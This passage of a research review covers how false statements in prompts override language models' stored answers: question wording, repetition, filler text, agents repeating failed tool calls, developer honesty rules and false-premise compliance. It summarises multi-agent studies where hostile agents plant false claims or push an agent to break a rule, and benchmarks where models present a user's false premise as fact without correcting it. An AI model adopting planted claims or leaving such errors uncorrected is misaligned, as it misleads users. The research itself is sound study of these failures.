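Post-training made Qwen3 more likely to abandon the stored answer and made Ministral's instruct models less likely to do so. Changes for some types of fact were much larger than the averages. For book authors, the share of completions that kept the stored answer fell by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 62 points in the Ministral instruct model of the same size. For capitals, however, Qwen3-8B's share rose by 5 points.

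The results therefore don't show that post-training generally makes models more or less suggestible. Even within one model family, they may not reflect a stable property, because rewording the question can change the result by more than any difference in the table.

### The wording of the question

Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement about a capital the same and varied what came after it. They compared the usual question with four alternatives, including a bare continuation, a possessive phrasing and a version beginning "Of course". Each of the 31 models received 2,000 prompts in each format.

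Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer to 0% of prompts with the usual question, 71% with the bare continuation, and 95% when the question began "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2% with the usual question to 95% with "Of course". Testing only the usual question would suggest that both models have almost no resistance to a false statement, but they usually give the stored answer after this small change of wording.

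"Of course" may work because, in ordinary text, it often introduces something everyone knows. The researchers didn't test this explanation and say it is still unclear which features of the wording matter.

The gap between the best and worst wording was smaller in older and smaller models. It was 7 to 16 points in the GPT-2 models, and in Pythia it ranged from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest. The gap may be small in the weakest models because a model that hasn't firmly stored an answer can't recall it under any wording.

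The paper gives two figures for the greatest effect of wording, "up to 80 percentage points" in the abstract and 95 in the body. The larger figure is the change in stored answers for Qwen3-14B, in the comparison across all 31 models without any extra text in the prompt. The abstract doesn't identify its comparison, but its figure probably comes from an earlier test on Pythia alone, which the appendix summarises as a change of at least 80 points in planted answers. If so, the figures cover different sets of models and don't conflict, and 95 is the maximum for the full study.

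This sensitivity to wording also affects the other findings, because the size and familiarity trends for capitals and the effect of post-training on them all come from the usual question format. For example, Qwen3-14B shows no familiarity trend in that format, but one might appear with a wording that leads the model to give its stored answers more often.

### Text around the false statement

Other text in the prompt also affects which answer the model ranks higher. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of filler, either prose about biology or statements about other capitals, between the false statement and the question. They also negated the statement, as in "The capital of Poland is not London." The table shows how often each Pythia model ranked the planted answer above the stored one.

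| Pythia model | False statement | Negated statement | False statement, then biology prose | False statement, then other capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 97% | 93% | 70% |
| 410M | 89% | 81% | 90% | 49% |
| 1B | 84% | 68% | 70% | 52% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 27% | 95% | 34% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 9% | 93% | 41% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 23% | 81% | 36% |
| 12B | 51% | 9% | 62% | 31% |

The smallest model chose London almost every time, whether the prompt said that London was the capital or that it was not. The larger models responded to the negation, but in 9% of cases Pythia-12B still preferred the city that the prompt had ruled out. The planted answers in the negated column can't come from believing the statement, so some of those in the first column may also come merely from the city's name appearing in the prompt. Negation has a less predictable effect on other kinds of fact. Du, Snæbjarnarson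 and colleagues found that it made statements more persuasive for some relations and less persuasive for others.

The biology prose contains no information about capitals, yet it raised the share of planted answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%. In some other model families it lowered the share, by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral base model. The share also rose in a few models outside Pythia, including by 18 points in Qwen3-1.7B.

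The filler's content also matters, though not always in obvious ways. A Wikipedia article about the country in the question, with the capital's name removed, made little difference. An article about the planted city's country increased planted answers, but not significantly more than an article about an unrelated country did.

The position of the false statement also changed the result. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of planted answers was 93% when the biology prose came between the false statement and the question, but 41% when the prose came first and the false statement directly preceded the question. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply copy whatever they read most recently. When the filler was statements about other capitals, the share was usually lowest with the false statement in the middle. In Pythia-1.4B, with 512 tokens of this filler, it was 8% with the false statement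 in the middle and 30% with the false statement first.

Passages that supported the falsehood had a much more consistent effect. ParaConflict's passage about France, for example, names Beijing as the capital and then praises its culture and landmarks. Fouilhé and colleagues compared these passages with ParaConflict's short prompts across all six relations. The share of planted answers was higher with the passages in all 31 models, and the average rose from 71% to 92%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had the largest increase, from 39% to 97%. GPT-2 models barely changed because they already gave the planted answer about nine times in ten. Ministral's instruct models were the most resistant, giving the planted answer 71 to 76% of the time after the passage.

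The passages differ from the short prompts in more than their detailed evidence, so comparing them doesn't establish that such evidence affects a model's answers more than a bare assertion does. The passage about France also names Beijing three times, and Fouilhé and colleagues found in a separate test that repeating a bare falsehood is enough to increase planted answers. The passages also end with a question and the start of an answer, while the short prompts have no question. Neither study includes a passage of the same length that names the planted answer only once, which would help to separate the effect of the argument from that of repetition.

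Fouilhé and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the capitals prompts to find the layer at which each model's preference becomes readable. In most cases, the preference became readable only in the late layers. The competition may still begin earlier, since a hidden state can contain information about an answer in a form that can't be read with the logit lens.

### Testing assistants on raw text

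Both the reproduction and the original study treat the prompt as text to continue. This suits base models, but the reproduction also includes post-trained models, which people normally use through a chat format that marks the user's words. Fouilhé and colleagues left out these markers so that every model would receive the same text. The ten-token limit on written answers also prevents a reasoning model from working through the conflict before it answers.

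These choices make the comparison between models fairer, but they limit what it shows about assistants. Qwen3-14B's 0% describes its response to a particular piece of raw text. In a chat, the same model might point out the error or treat the false statement as information the user wants it to accept.

There is some evidence that the effect persists in a chat format. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 received one false sentence and a question as a chat message. They gave the false sentence's answer 99% and 98% of the time, although they had answered only 52% and 62% of the questions correctly without it. Letting models reason doesn't reliably prevent the effect either. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested current chat models only on questions they could answer, and on most of the datasets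 the models still usually adopted the answer in a false document.

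## What repetition adds

In the larger Pythia models, one copy of a false sentence often fails to override the stored answer, but a second copy is enough. Fouilhé and colleagues put one, two, four or eight copies of a false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London.", before the usual question about that country's capital. Only the number of copies changed, so this test isolates repetition, which the GPT-J experiment did not. They ran 2,000 prompts on each of seven Pythia base models and counted how often the false city was more probable than the stored one.

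With two copies, every model preferred the planted city in 85 to 97% of prompts. The second copy had the largest effect on Pythia-2.8B, raising its rate from 29% to at least 85%. Pythia-160M was already at 96% after one copy, so it had almost no room to increase. Using four or eight copies added little.

Repeating the false claim seems to matter more than repeating its sentence form, since true statements about other capitals in the same form lowered the share of planted answers in most of these models. Those statements also put more text between the falsehood and the question, which may explain part of the difference.

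### Adding up evidence

One way to describe these results is to treat each copy as a piece of evidence and add the pieces together. The convenient scale for this is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. For two competing tokens, it equals the difference between their logits. A simple model of the planted answer's log-odds after N copies is

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting value, which is negative if the model favours the stored answer, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. If α is 0, every copy adds the same amount. The two answers are equally likely when N reaches (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

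The table applies this to the invented example from the first section, in which London's logit is 8 higher than Oslo's and one false statement adds 5 to Oslo's.

| Copies | Log-odds of Oslo, equal returns (α = 0) | Probability of Oslo | Log-odds of Oslo, diminishing returns (α = 0.5) | Probability of Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% | −8 | 0.03% |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | −3 | 5% |
| 2 | +2 | 88% | −0.9 | 28% |
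| 4 | +12 | over 99.9% | +2 | 88% |
| 8 | +32 | over 99.9% | +6.1 | 99.8% |

If each copy adds the same amount to the log-odds, the second copy raises Oslo's probability from 5% to 88%. Later copies hardly change the probability because it can't rise much further. A plateau after two copies therefore doesn't show that later copies have less effect inside the model.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula of this kind to real models. They gave the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers written as a particular character, such as a psychopath, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit the character. They also pushed the model towards or away from the character by adding a vector to its hidden states, which shifts only b in their formula.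 When they tested the formula on strengths of this push that they had not used to fit it, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour across five characters.

That is good evidence for the S-shaped curve, but weaker evidence that the model is updating a belief. The formula has four adjustable parameters, and the researchers fitted it to averages over many prompts. Their examples also differed from one another, whereas copies of a sentence are identical. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which fits a similar formula to models that learn a graph's structure from their prompts, attributes the diminishing returns to correlation between observations, and identical copies are perfectly correlated. A reader who treated the prompt purely as evidence about Poland would learn almost nothing from the second copy, so α should be close to 1.

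Pythia-2.8B responded more strongly to the second copy than the copy's value as evidence about Poland would justify. The copy is better evidence about how the text will continue.

The next table converts the Pythia results into log-odds. Fouilhé and colleagues report the two-copy results only as a range across all seven models, so the last column gives the smallest and largest changes consistent with that range.

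| Pythia model | Planted answers after one copy | Log-odds | Change from the second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | +3.2 | −1.4 to +0.3 |
| 410M | 89% | +2.1 | −0.4 to +1.4 |
| 1B | 84% | +1.7 | +0.1 to +1.8 |
| 1.4B | 47% | −0.1 | +1.9 to +3.6 |
| 2.8B | 29% | −0.9 | +2.6 to +4.4 |
| 6.9B | 54% | +0.2 | +1.6 to +3.3 |
| 12B | 51% | 0.0 | +1.7 to +3.4 |

These log-odds describe a share of prompts, not a single prompt, so they only roughly indicate how far the logits moved. The simple model fits the four largest language models well. If each further copy added 2.6 to Pythia-2.8B's log-odds, four copies would produce planted answers in 99.9% of prompts, which agrees with the observed plateau.

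It fits the smallest model less well. An increase of 2.6 would have taken Pythia-160M from 96% to 99.7%, but its share after two copies was at most 97%. Each model could have its own γ, but it would be odd for a second copy to sway Pythia-160M the least when the first copy swayed it the most. A ceiling below 100% is a simpler explanation. For example, a small model might give some rare city names such a low probability that no number of copies puts them first. *Belief or Circuitry?* allows for this by including a separate final accuracy in its formula, which can be below 100%.

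The results can't determine α, because all but one of the copy counts lie on the plateau. It would help to measure the logits after each copy, and to start with a false statement weak enough that its effect could increase several times before reaching the plateau.

### Why repeated sentences reinforce themselves

Research on repetition in generated text began because language models that always choose the most probable next token often get stuck repeating a sentence. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied this by giving a 750-million-parameter model up to 100 copies of the same sentence. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens.

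A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in the sentence. The average probability rose with further copies, then levelled off. Ordinary sentences started with a higher probability than random ones, and their probability rose faster and higher. If the same holds for false statements, a plausible planted answer such as Oslo should gain more from repetition than an arbitrary word.

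The model probably didn't learn this from repeated sentences in its training text, where only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned to copy the next token from an earlier passage when the preceding words match that passage. This is useful for names and set phrases, which recur throughout long documents. The researchers reduced the repetition by training the model further on artificially repeated sentences and penalising it when the probabilities it gave them rose. Its text did not get worse.

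This explanation fits a repetition-distracted prompt, where the model has to finish a sentence that has already appeared twice. It fits the Pythia test less directly, because a question separates the false statements from the answer. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) suggests that an exact match isn't necessary. Repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1, but some reinforcement occurred even when the repeated passages shared only one token.

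The effect also appears in newer speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that can listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into the models' speech and counted how often each model said it over the next 20 seconds. Both said it more often after more insertions.

More copies do not always make a word more likely. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a single noun up to 30 times and measured its probability in two places. Immediately after the block of copies, the probability rose and then levelled off, as in the earlier work. In a new sentence after the block, it usually rose and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability in the new sentence was 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30.

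Wang reports a decline in all 13 models, but the main statistic compares each word's final probability with its highest probability. The drop from highest to final can't be negative, so random variation alone would produce an apparent decline. The average curves, which are better evidence, fell before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. The evidence formula can't produce such a fall, because every copy raises the log-odds when γ is positive.

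The nouns Wang repeated were not claims and did not compete with a stored answer, so it is unclear whether repeated falsehoods would show the same decline. The Pythia test stopped at eight copies, while some of Wang's curves did not peak until 10 or 20.

### One claim repeated, or many different ones

Many different falsehoods can have much less effect than one repeated falsehood. In an informal experiment, GPT-4 received lists of up to 1,024 false sums, such as "1+3=7", each list followed by an unfinished sum. The experiment used 100 prompts for each list length. Wrong completions became more common as the list grew to 32 sums, then less common, then more common again, but never exceeded 38 in 100.

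The comparison with Pythia is loose, since GPT-4 is a much larger, post-trained model and can calculate a sum instead of recalling it. A more basic difference is that two statements that London is Poland's capital support the same wrong answer, while a list of false sums doesn't favor any particular wrong answer to the next one. Two single-digit numbers can add up to anything from 2 to 18, which leaves 16 wrong totals, so GPT-4 could put 70% of its probability on wrong totals and still have the right one as its most likely answer.

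Varied examples can be very effective when they follow a rule that determines the next answer. Bigelow and colleagues found that after seeing enough different statements answered in the same character, the model answered in that character nearly every time. They found a similar curve when the examples consistently swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. The effect seems to depend on whether the earlier text points to one specific answer, either by repeating it or by following a rule that implies it.

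Repetition can also outweigh the credibility of a source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting information from invented sources. The models generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference. One countermeasure reduced the bias towards repeated information by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. The conflict in these tests was between two passages in the prompt, so the results don't show how repetition affects a conflict between the prompt and a model's stored answer.

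### Repetition in agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, often by writing calls to software tools. When a call fails, the surrounding software usually adds both the call and the error message to the text that the model reads next. The error message is meant to keep the model from repeating the call, but that text also contains a copy of the failed call.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office. A record of one failed call made every model more likely to repeat that call. The call's log-probability rose by an average of 17.4 *nats*, where each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The increase is so large partly because it is summed over every token in the call, at about one nat per token.

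In two of these models, Gumaan also recorded the same failure two or three times. Compared with one failure, two raised the log-probability of the failed call by 3.3 nats and three by 4.0, making the call about 28 and 56 times as likely. The third failure added only 0.7 nats, so the effect of each repetition seems to diminish strongly. Some of this flattening may occur because a log-probability can't rise above zero, and one of the two models would already have reproduced the failed call exactly in 43% of cases after one failure.

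Most of the effect came from the text of the call, regardless of its recorded outcome. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the increase remained. When Gumaan kept the error information but replaced the call with a short description of what had gone wrong, the log-probability fell by 13.2 nats.

An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on this quantity (estimated change +0.07 nats, 95% interval −0.07 to +0.21). When one of the models worked freely on 24 tasks, the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure was 31% without the instruction and 24% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger models within the same family were less prone to repeat failed calls, so these figures probably overstate the problem for the much larger models that usually run as agents.

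Repeated claims can also mislead larger models when several agents share a conversation. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) studied records of a meeting-scheduling task in which hostile agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2. In 220 cases where an agent had accepted the claim, Chidichimo deleted selected messages from the history and asked the same model again whether the participant was travelling.

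| Messages deleted | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most influential message | 50% |
| A random set, as large as the selected set | 41% |
| The selected set (8.2 of 16.8 messages on average) | 2% |

Deleting the selected set also raised the share of correct answers from 18% to 80%. To choose the set, a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, measured how the log-odds of the false answer changed when different messages were removed or kept. A message was *necessary* to the extent that removing it lowered the log-odds, and *sufficient* to the extent that it raised them on its own. Chidichimo classified the support as redundant in 188 of the 220 cases, meaning at least two messages were each sufficient alone.

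The evidence model explains why deleting one message has so little effect. In the equal-returns example above, eight copies give Oslo log-odds of +32. Removing one leaves +27, so the answer doesn't change. Deleting any one copy makes it look unimportant because the others are enough to produce the same answer. Chidichimo found the same pattern in conversations constructed to lead an agent to break a rule. Deleting the most influential message reduced violations from 99% to 81% when two interchangeable messages supported the violation, but violations stayed at 99% when there were three.

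The number of cases labelled redundant depends partly on the method, which caps the log-odds at 16 to 1 and ignores any support beyond that. The cap doesn't affect the deletion results, because Chidichimo tested the deletions on the original models. But those models had no stored answer about an invented participant's travel plans, so the experiment shows that repeated messages can sustain a false answer, but not whether they could do so against a fact learned in training.

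### Rating a repeated claim as true

A model can repeat "London" without treating the statement about Poland as true. The failed tool calls show this kind of copying, since the models became more likely to write a call that the text had just described as a failure. To test whether repetition affects judgements of truth, researchers need to measure a response that the model can't produce by copying the claim.

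*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies and found that people have a small tendency to rate statements as truer after seeing them before (a standardised effect of 0.37).

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four language models for the same effect. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. It then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 on truth, importance, interest or sentiment, with a separate run for each. If repetition raised every rating, the cause could be general familiarity, which psychologists call *mere exposure*. A larger increase for truth would point to an illusory truth effect.

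The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated statements than new ones, based on about 336,000 ratings of 100 statements.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

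Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more, which suggests a mere exposure effect. Llama's truth ratings rose very slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly, and its interest ratings fell for repeated statements.

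The design compares statements a model saw five times with statements it had never seen, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a single exposure, which the Pythia test could do. Differences in the other posts in the feed also accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, while the model, the type of rating and repetition together accounted for only 6.4%. The results for Gemma and Qwen are large enough to take seriously, but Llama's increase of a tenth of a point has little practical importance.

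Repetition may affect a model's answers and its truth ratings differently. Bouleimen and colleagues note that *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation* (2024) found that repeated false information quickly reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were resilient. The truth ratings of Llama 3.1 8B, a later model from the same developer as Llama 2, barely changed. The models and prompts differ too much for this comparison to show that answers and ratings respond differently. Researchers could test this by having the same model complete a repeated falsehood in one run and rate its truth in another.

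## What an instruction adds to a false statement

GPT-J's answer of "Oslo" was correct because the prompt included the instruction "Repeat exactly". Other requests are harder to judge because they can rely on a false statement without asking the model to repeat it.

| Request, after or containing the falsehood | Answering with Oslo | Answering with London |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the sentence exactly. | Correct copy | Copying error |
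| What is the capital of England? | Override | Correct answer |
| Write 50 words on Oslo as England's capital, with no extra comments. | Depends on what the user wants | Depends on what the user wants |

The words in the last row could come from a novelist who wants the false version or from a student who made a mistake and would want to know.

### What developers' rules permit

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the Model Spec itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Some of the rules are "user-level", meaning users can explicitly override them, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi's commentary on the October 2026 version. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the rule against lying was user-level in the February 2025 version.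 If it still is, the Model Spec allows a model to copy a false sentence exactly when a user asks it to.

In the third request in the table, unlike the others, the user hasn't explicitly asked for a falsehood. The October version requires the model to do more than follow instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. By the same reasoning, "no extra comments" is a request about form, so the model should probably still mention the error. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

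Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, so role-play and persuasive writing that a user requests don't count as lying. Copying a false statement exactly on request would presumably be acceptable for the same reason, but an essay that presents a user's mistake as fact would be harder to defend.

### Changing the word before the falsehood

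In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of command affects a base model. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They then replaced "Redefine" with five other words or phrases, using the same 6,098 prompts each time. GPT-2 small had completed all these facts correctly when the prompt left out the false statement.

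The table shows how often the model gave the stored answer, as a share of the cases where it gave either the stored or the planted answer.

| Opening | Stored answers |
|---|---|
| Review | 1.9% |
| Fact Check | 3.4% |
| Verify | 4.3% |
| Redefine | 5.0% |
| Validate | 6.3% |
| Assess | 6.4% |
| Redefine, followed by a question | 49.8% |

The instruction "Fact Check" produced fewer stored answers than "Redefine", the opposite of what one would expect from their meanings. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that "Review" and "Fact Check" often begin the titles of articles that found evidence for a claim, while "Assess" and "Validate" imply doubt. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't explain why "Verify" also produced fewer stored answers than "Redefine".

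In the last row, the prompts end with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", instead of an unfinished sentence. This row uses a different set of 4,329 prompts, but the difference of about 45 percentage points is far larger than any effect of the opening word. Most of the override in this model seems to come from letting it finish a sentence it has just seen.

The test has no condition without an opening word, so it only compares commands with one another and can't show the effect of adding one. It may also overstate how often the model recalls the stored answer. In the dataset that supplied many of the prompts, more than half of the facts concerned vehicles, computers or electronics, and product names such as "Honda Aviator" include the name of the correct company, which the model could copy from the prompt without recalling anything.

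### An instruction to match earlier mistakes

A preregistered follow-up to the false-sums experiment tested GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, and varied both the number of earlier mistakes and the instruction. Each conversation contained zero to ten earlier questions, such as whether apples are red or blue, each with a wrong answer attributed to the model. The model then answered a new question of the same kind. The opening instructions had ten versions, ranging from no addition to a statement that the model always answers incorrectly. When there were earlier mistakes, the experiment ran 100 conversations for each combination of instruction and number of mistakes.

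With no added instruction, one or two earlier mistakes made little difference. Each further mistake raised the share of wrong answers by roughly 7 percentage points, to about 70% after ten. Telling the model that it always answers correctly, or telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless, produced much the same pattern. There was no significant difference between stated IQs of 100 and 1,000, although the researcher had predicted that describing the model as extremely intelligent would strengthen the effect.

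One instruction was to match the accuracy of the model's previous answers, which meant answering wrongly if they were wrong. With this instruction, the share of wrong answers rose steeply and exceeded 90% after four mistakes. An instruction to choose between a character who is always right and one who is always wrong had a similar effect. When the instruction was to answer incorrectly, more than 95% of answers were wrong, regardless of how many mistakes came before.

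On their own, the earlier mistakes were therefore a weak cue whose effect built up slowly. Adding the instruction to be consistent made them the pattern to follow, so a wrong answer became the correct response to the instruction, just as "Oslo" is the correct response to "Repeat exactly".

Wrong answers became much more common here than with GPT-4's false sums, perhaps because each question had only two choices, so a pattern of wrong answers determined exactly which word should come next. The models also differed, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

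### False premises inside routine requests

Some requests for short summaries in a particular format contain errors. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied how specifying the form of the answer affects whether a model corrects them.

They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 false premises, then reviewed each one by hand. One premise, for instance, asks about the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, although the car launched in 2012. Others mention a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic or Einstein's Nobel Prize for relativity. The researchers presented each premise alone and then inside a longer request with up to three additions:

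- background, such as "I'm a grad student"
- an output specification, such as a word limit or LaTeX format
- a scope instruction, such as "no disclaimers needed"

A language model judged the responses after being told what was false in each premise. On a sample of 200, its judgments of whether the response corrected the error matched those of human annotators 93.5% of the time.

| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected in a task | Corrections lost | Full compliance in the single-request test |
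|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% | 4.3% |

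The first three columns of figures are the main results. The last column comes from a separate test in the appendix that also combined all the additions. The appendix labels one model only "Qwen3.5", which is probably Qwen3.5-Plus. "Full compliance" means the response treated the falsehood as fact, without hedging.

For GPT-5.1, the main results suggest that adding a task eliminates nearly all corrections, but in the appendix the model fully complied with only 30% of premises. The difference probably comes from how Chen and colleagues counted. In the main test, they tried up to ten versions of the task for each premise and counted the correction as lost if the model fully complied with any of them. GPT-5.1's 10.0% is therefore the share of premises that it corrected when they were presented alone and never fully complied with in any version of the task. It doesn't measure how often a user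 would have seen a correction.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. If a model complies with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that it complies at least once in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *p* = 0.04 gives 34%, close to the reported 31%. For GPT-5.1, *p* = 0.30 gives 97%, compared with the reported 90%. Some errors are easier to notice than others, so attempts on the same premise aren't independent, which would lower the real figures.

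The main results help estimate whether at least one ordinary wording will get the model to accept a falsehood. The appendix gives a better estimate of the effect of a single request, which is still large. GPT-5.1 fully complied with 0.7% of premises presented alone, and Gemini with 1.3%.

### Which part of the request matters

Chen and colleagues also added one component at a time. The table shows the full compliance rate for three models and the average increase across all six models tested.

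| Addition to the premise | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Average increase, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 1.3% | 3.3% | n/a |
| Background | 1.3% | 0.3% | 8.0% | +0.4 points |
| Request for brevity | 3.3% | 2.3% | 11.3% | +2.2 |
| Output format | 3.0% | 5.5% | 11.7% | +3.3 |
| Style | 4.0% | 9.7% | 22.0% | +6.1 |
| Length limit | 9.0% | 17.7% | 24.7% | +8.9 |
| Implicit scope instruction | 12.0% | 14.3% | 28.7% | +10.1 |
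| All combined | 30.0% | 58.3% | 60.0% | +32.6 |

The paper calls scope instructions the main reason models leave false premises uncorrected, but a length limit suppressed corrections nearly as much on average and more in Gemini. The background sentence had almost no effect. Even the prompts that presented a premise alone asked the model to describe, summarise or analyse something, so a task doesn't seem to be enough to prevent corrections, and restrictions on the answer matter more.

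A length limit may increase GPT-5.1's full compliance by leaving no room for a correction. Its rate fell from 18.3% with a 50-word limit to 11.7% with a 3,000-word limit, about the same as with no limit. Gemini's rate rose from 29.3% to 39.5% over the same range but was only 14.7% with no limit, so for Gemini the presence of a limit seems to matter more than its size.

More explicit scope instructions had a much greater effect. GPT-5.1 fully complied with 10.3% of premises when the request had no scope instruction, 61.0% when it implied that the basics didn't need verifying, and 90.0% when it asked the model to state the premise as fact without caveats. The printed examples also vary the user's background and the word limit, so the scope instruction may not account for all of these increases.

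An even stronger version told the model to ignore its safety guidelines and not to question the premise. GPT-5.1's full compliance dropped to 38.0%, and the other three models in this test also complied less. Chen and colleagues suggest that such wording triggers the refusals models learn in safety training.

Some of the lost corrections are hard to call failures, because the user asked for no disclaimers. A model can sometimes follow that instruction and still be accurate by replacing a wrong year, such as 2008, with the right one, 2012, without comment. Chen and colleagues count this as a correction. A model can't do this for an event that never happened, which might help explain why Qwen3.5-9B fully complied with 68% of premises about fictional product versions but only 28% of those that credited an achievement to the wrong person or work.

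A model also has no stored answer to recall about a fictional version of a product, and it can't always tell an invented product from one released after its training. The benchmark contains no true premises, so it can't measure how often a model would contradict a user who was right.

### Whether the model notices the error

Chen and colleagues argue that the models represent the error internally and fail only when selecting a response. They base this on 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were stated alone but accepted when they were part of a task. At the words of the false claim, the hidden states in the two conditions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The model also assigned the claim's words about the same probability in both conditions.

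Neither result shows that the model noticed an error. In the printed examples, the background sentence comes before the claim, and the output specification and scope instruction come after it. Attention can't draw on later text, so the two later additions, which did the most to prevent corrections, couldn't have changed the hidden states at the claim, whether or not the model had noticed an error. Only the background sentence could have changed them, and it had almost no effect on compliance.

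The same applies to surprise, which Chen and colleagues measured mainly as perplexity. For a claim of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier text) ]

A claim's perplexity is high when the model gives its words a low probability, and instructions that come after the claim don't affect it. Claims with high perplexity in one condition also tended to have high perplexity in the other (a correlation of 0.96), as expected when the words are the same. A true sentence full of rare names would also have high perplexity in both conditions.

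A more informative test would add true versions of the premises. If the model assigned a lower probability to "2008" in the premise than to "2012" in both conditions, that would be some evidence that it had detected the discrepancy. Researchers could also train a probe to distinguish true claims from false ones, then apply it at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the instructions.

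The behavioural evidence is stronger, because Qwen3.5-9B corrected all 134 false premises when they appeared alone. It could therefore object to them, and in that sense it "knows" they are false, much as GPT-J "knows" that London is the capital of England. But it may have processed the longer request without detecting the error.

At the last position in the prompt, where instructions can have an effect, the hidden states separated most clearly in the middle layers (11 to 23 of 32). Compared with the plain condition, attention from that position to the false claim in the task condition was about 0.6 times as strong in early layers and 2 to 2.3 times as strong in later ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's compliance is fixed in the middle layers, before attention to the claim increases.

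However, every corrected example in this comparison was a plain request, and every uncorrected one contained extra instructions. The differences might therefore reflect whether the model complied, or merely the presence of text about LaTeX and word limits. Comparing corrected and uncorrected premises within the task condition would separate these explanations. There would be plenty of corrected examples, since Qwen3.5-9B corrected 157 premises in every version of the task.

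### Steering the model towards correction

Chen and colleagues used the difference between the two conditions to bring back some of the corrections. They took 30 new pairs of prompts, subtracted the last hidden state for the task version from that for the plain version, and averaged the results to get a direction *d*. While the model wrote its answer, they added this direction to its hidden state *h*:

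new h = h + α × d / |d|

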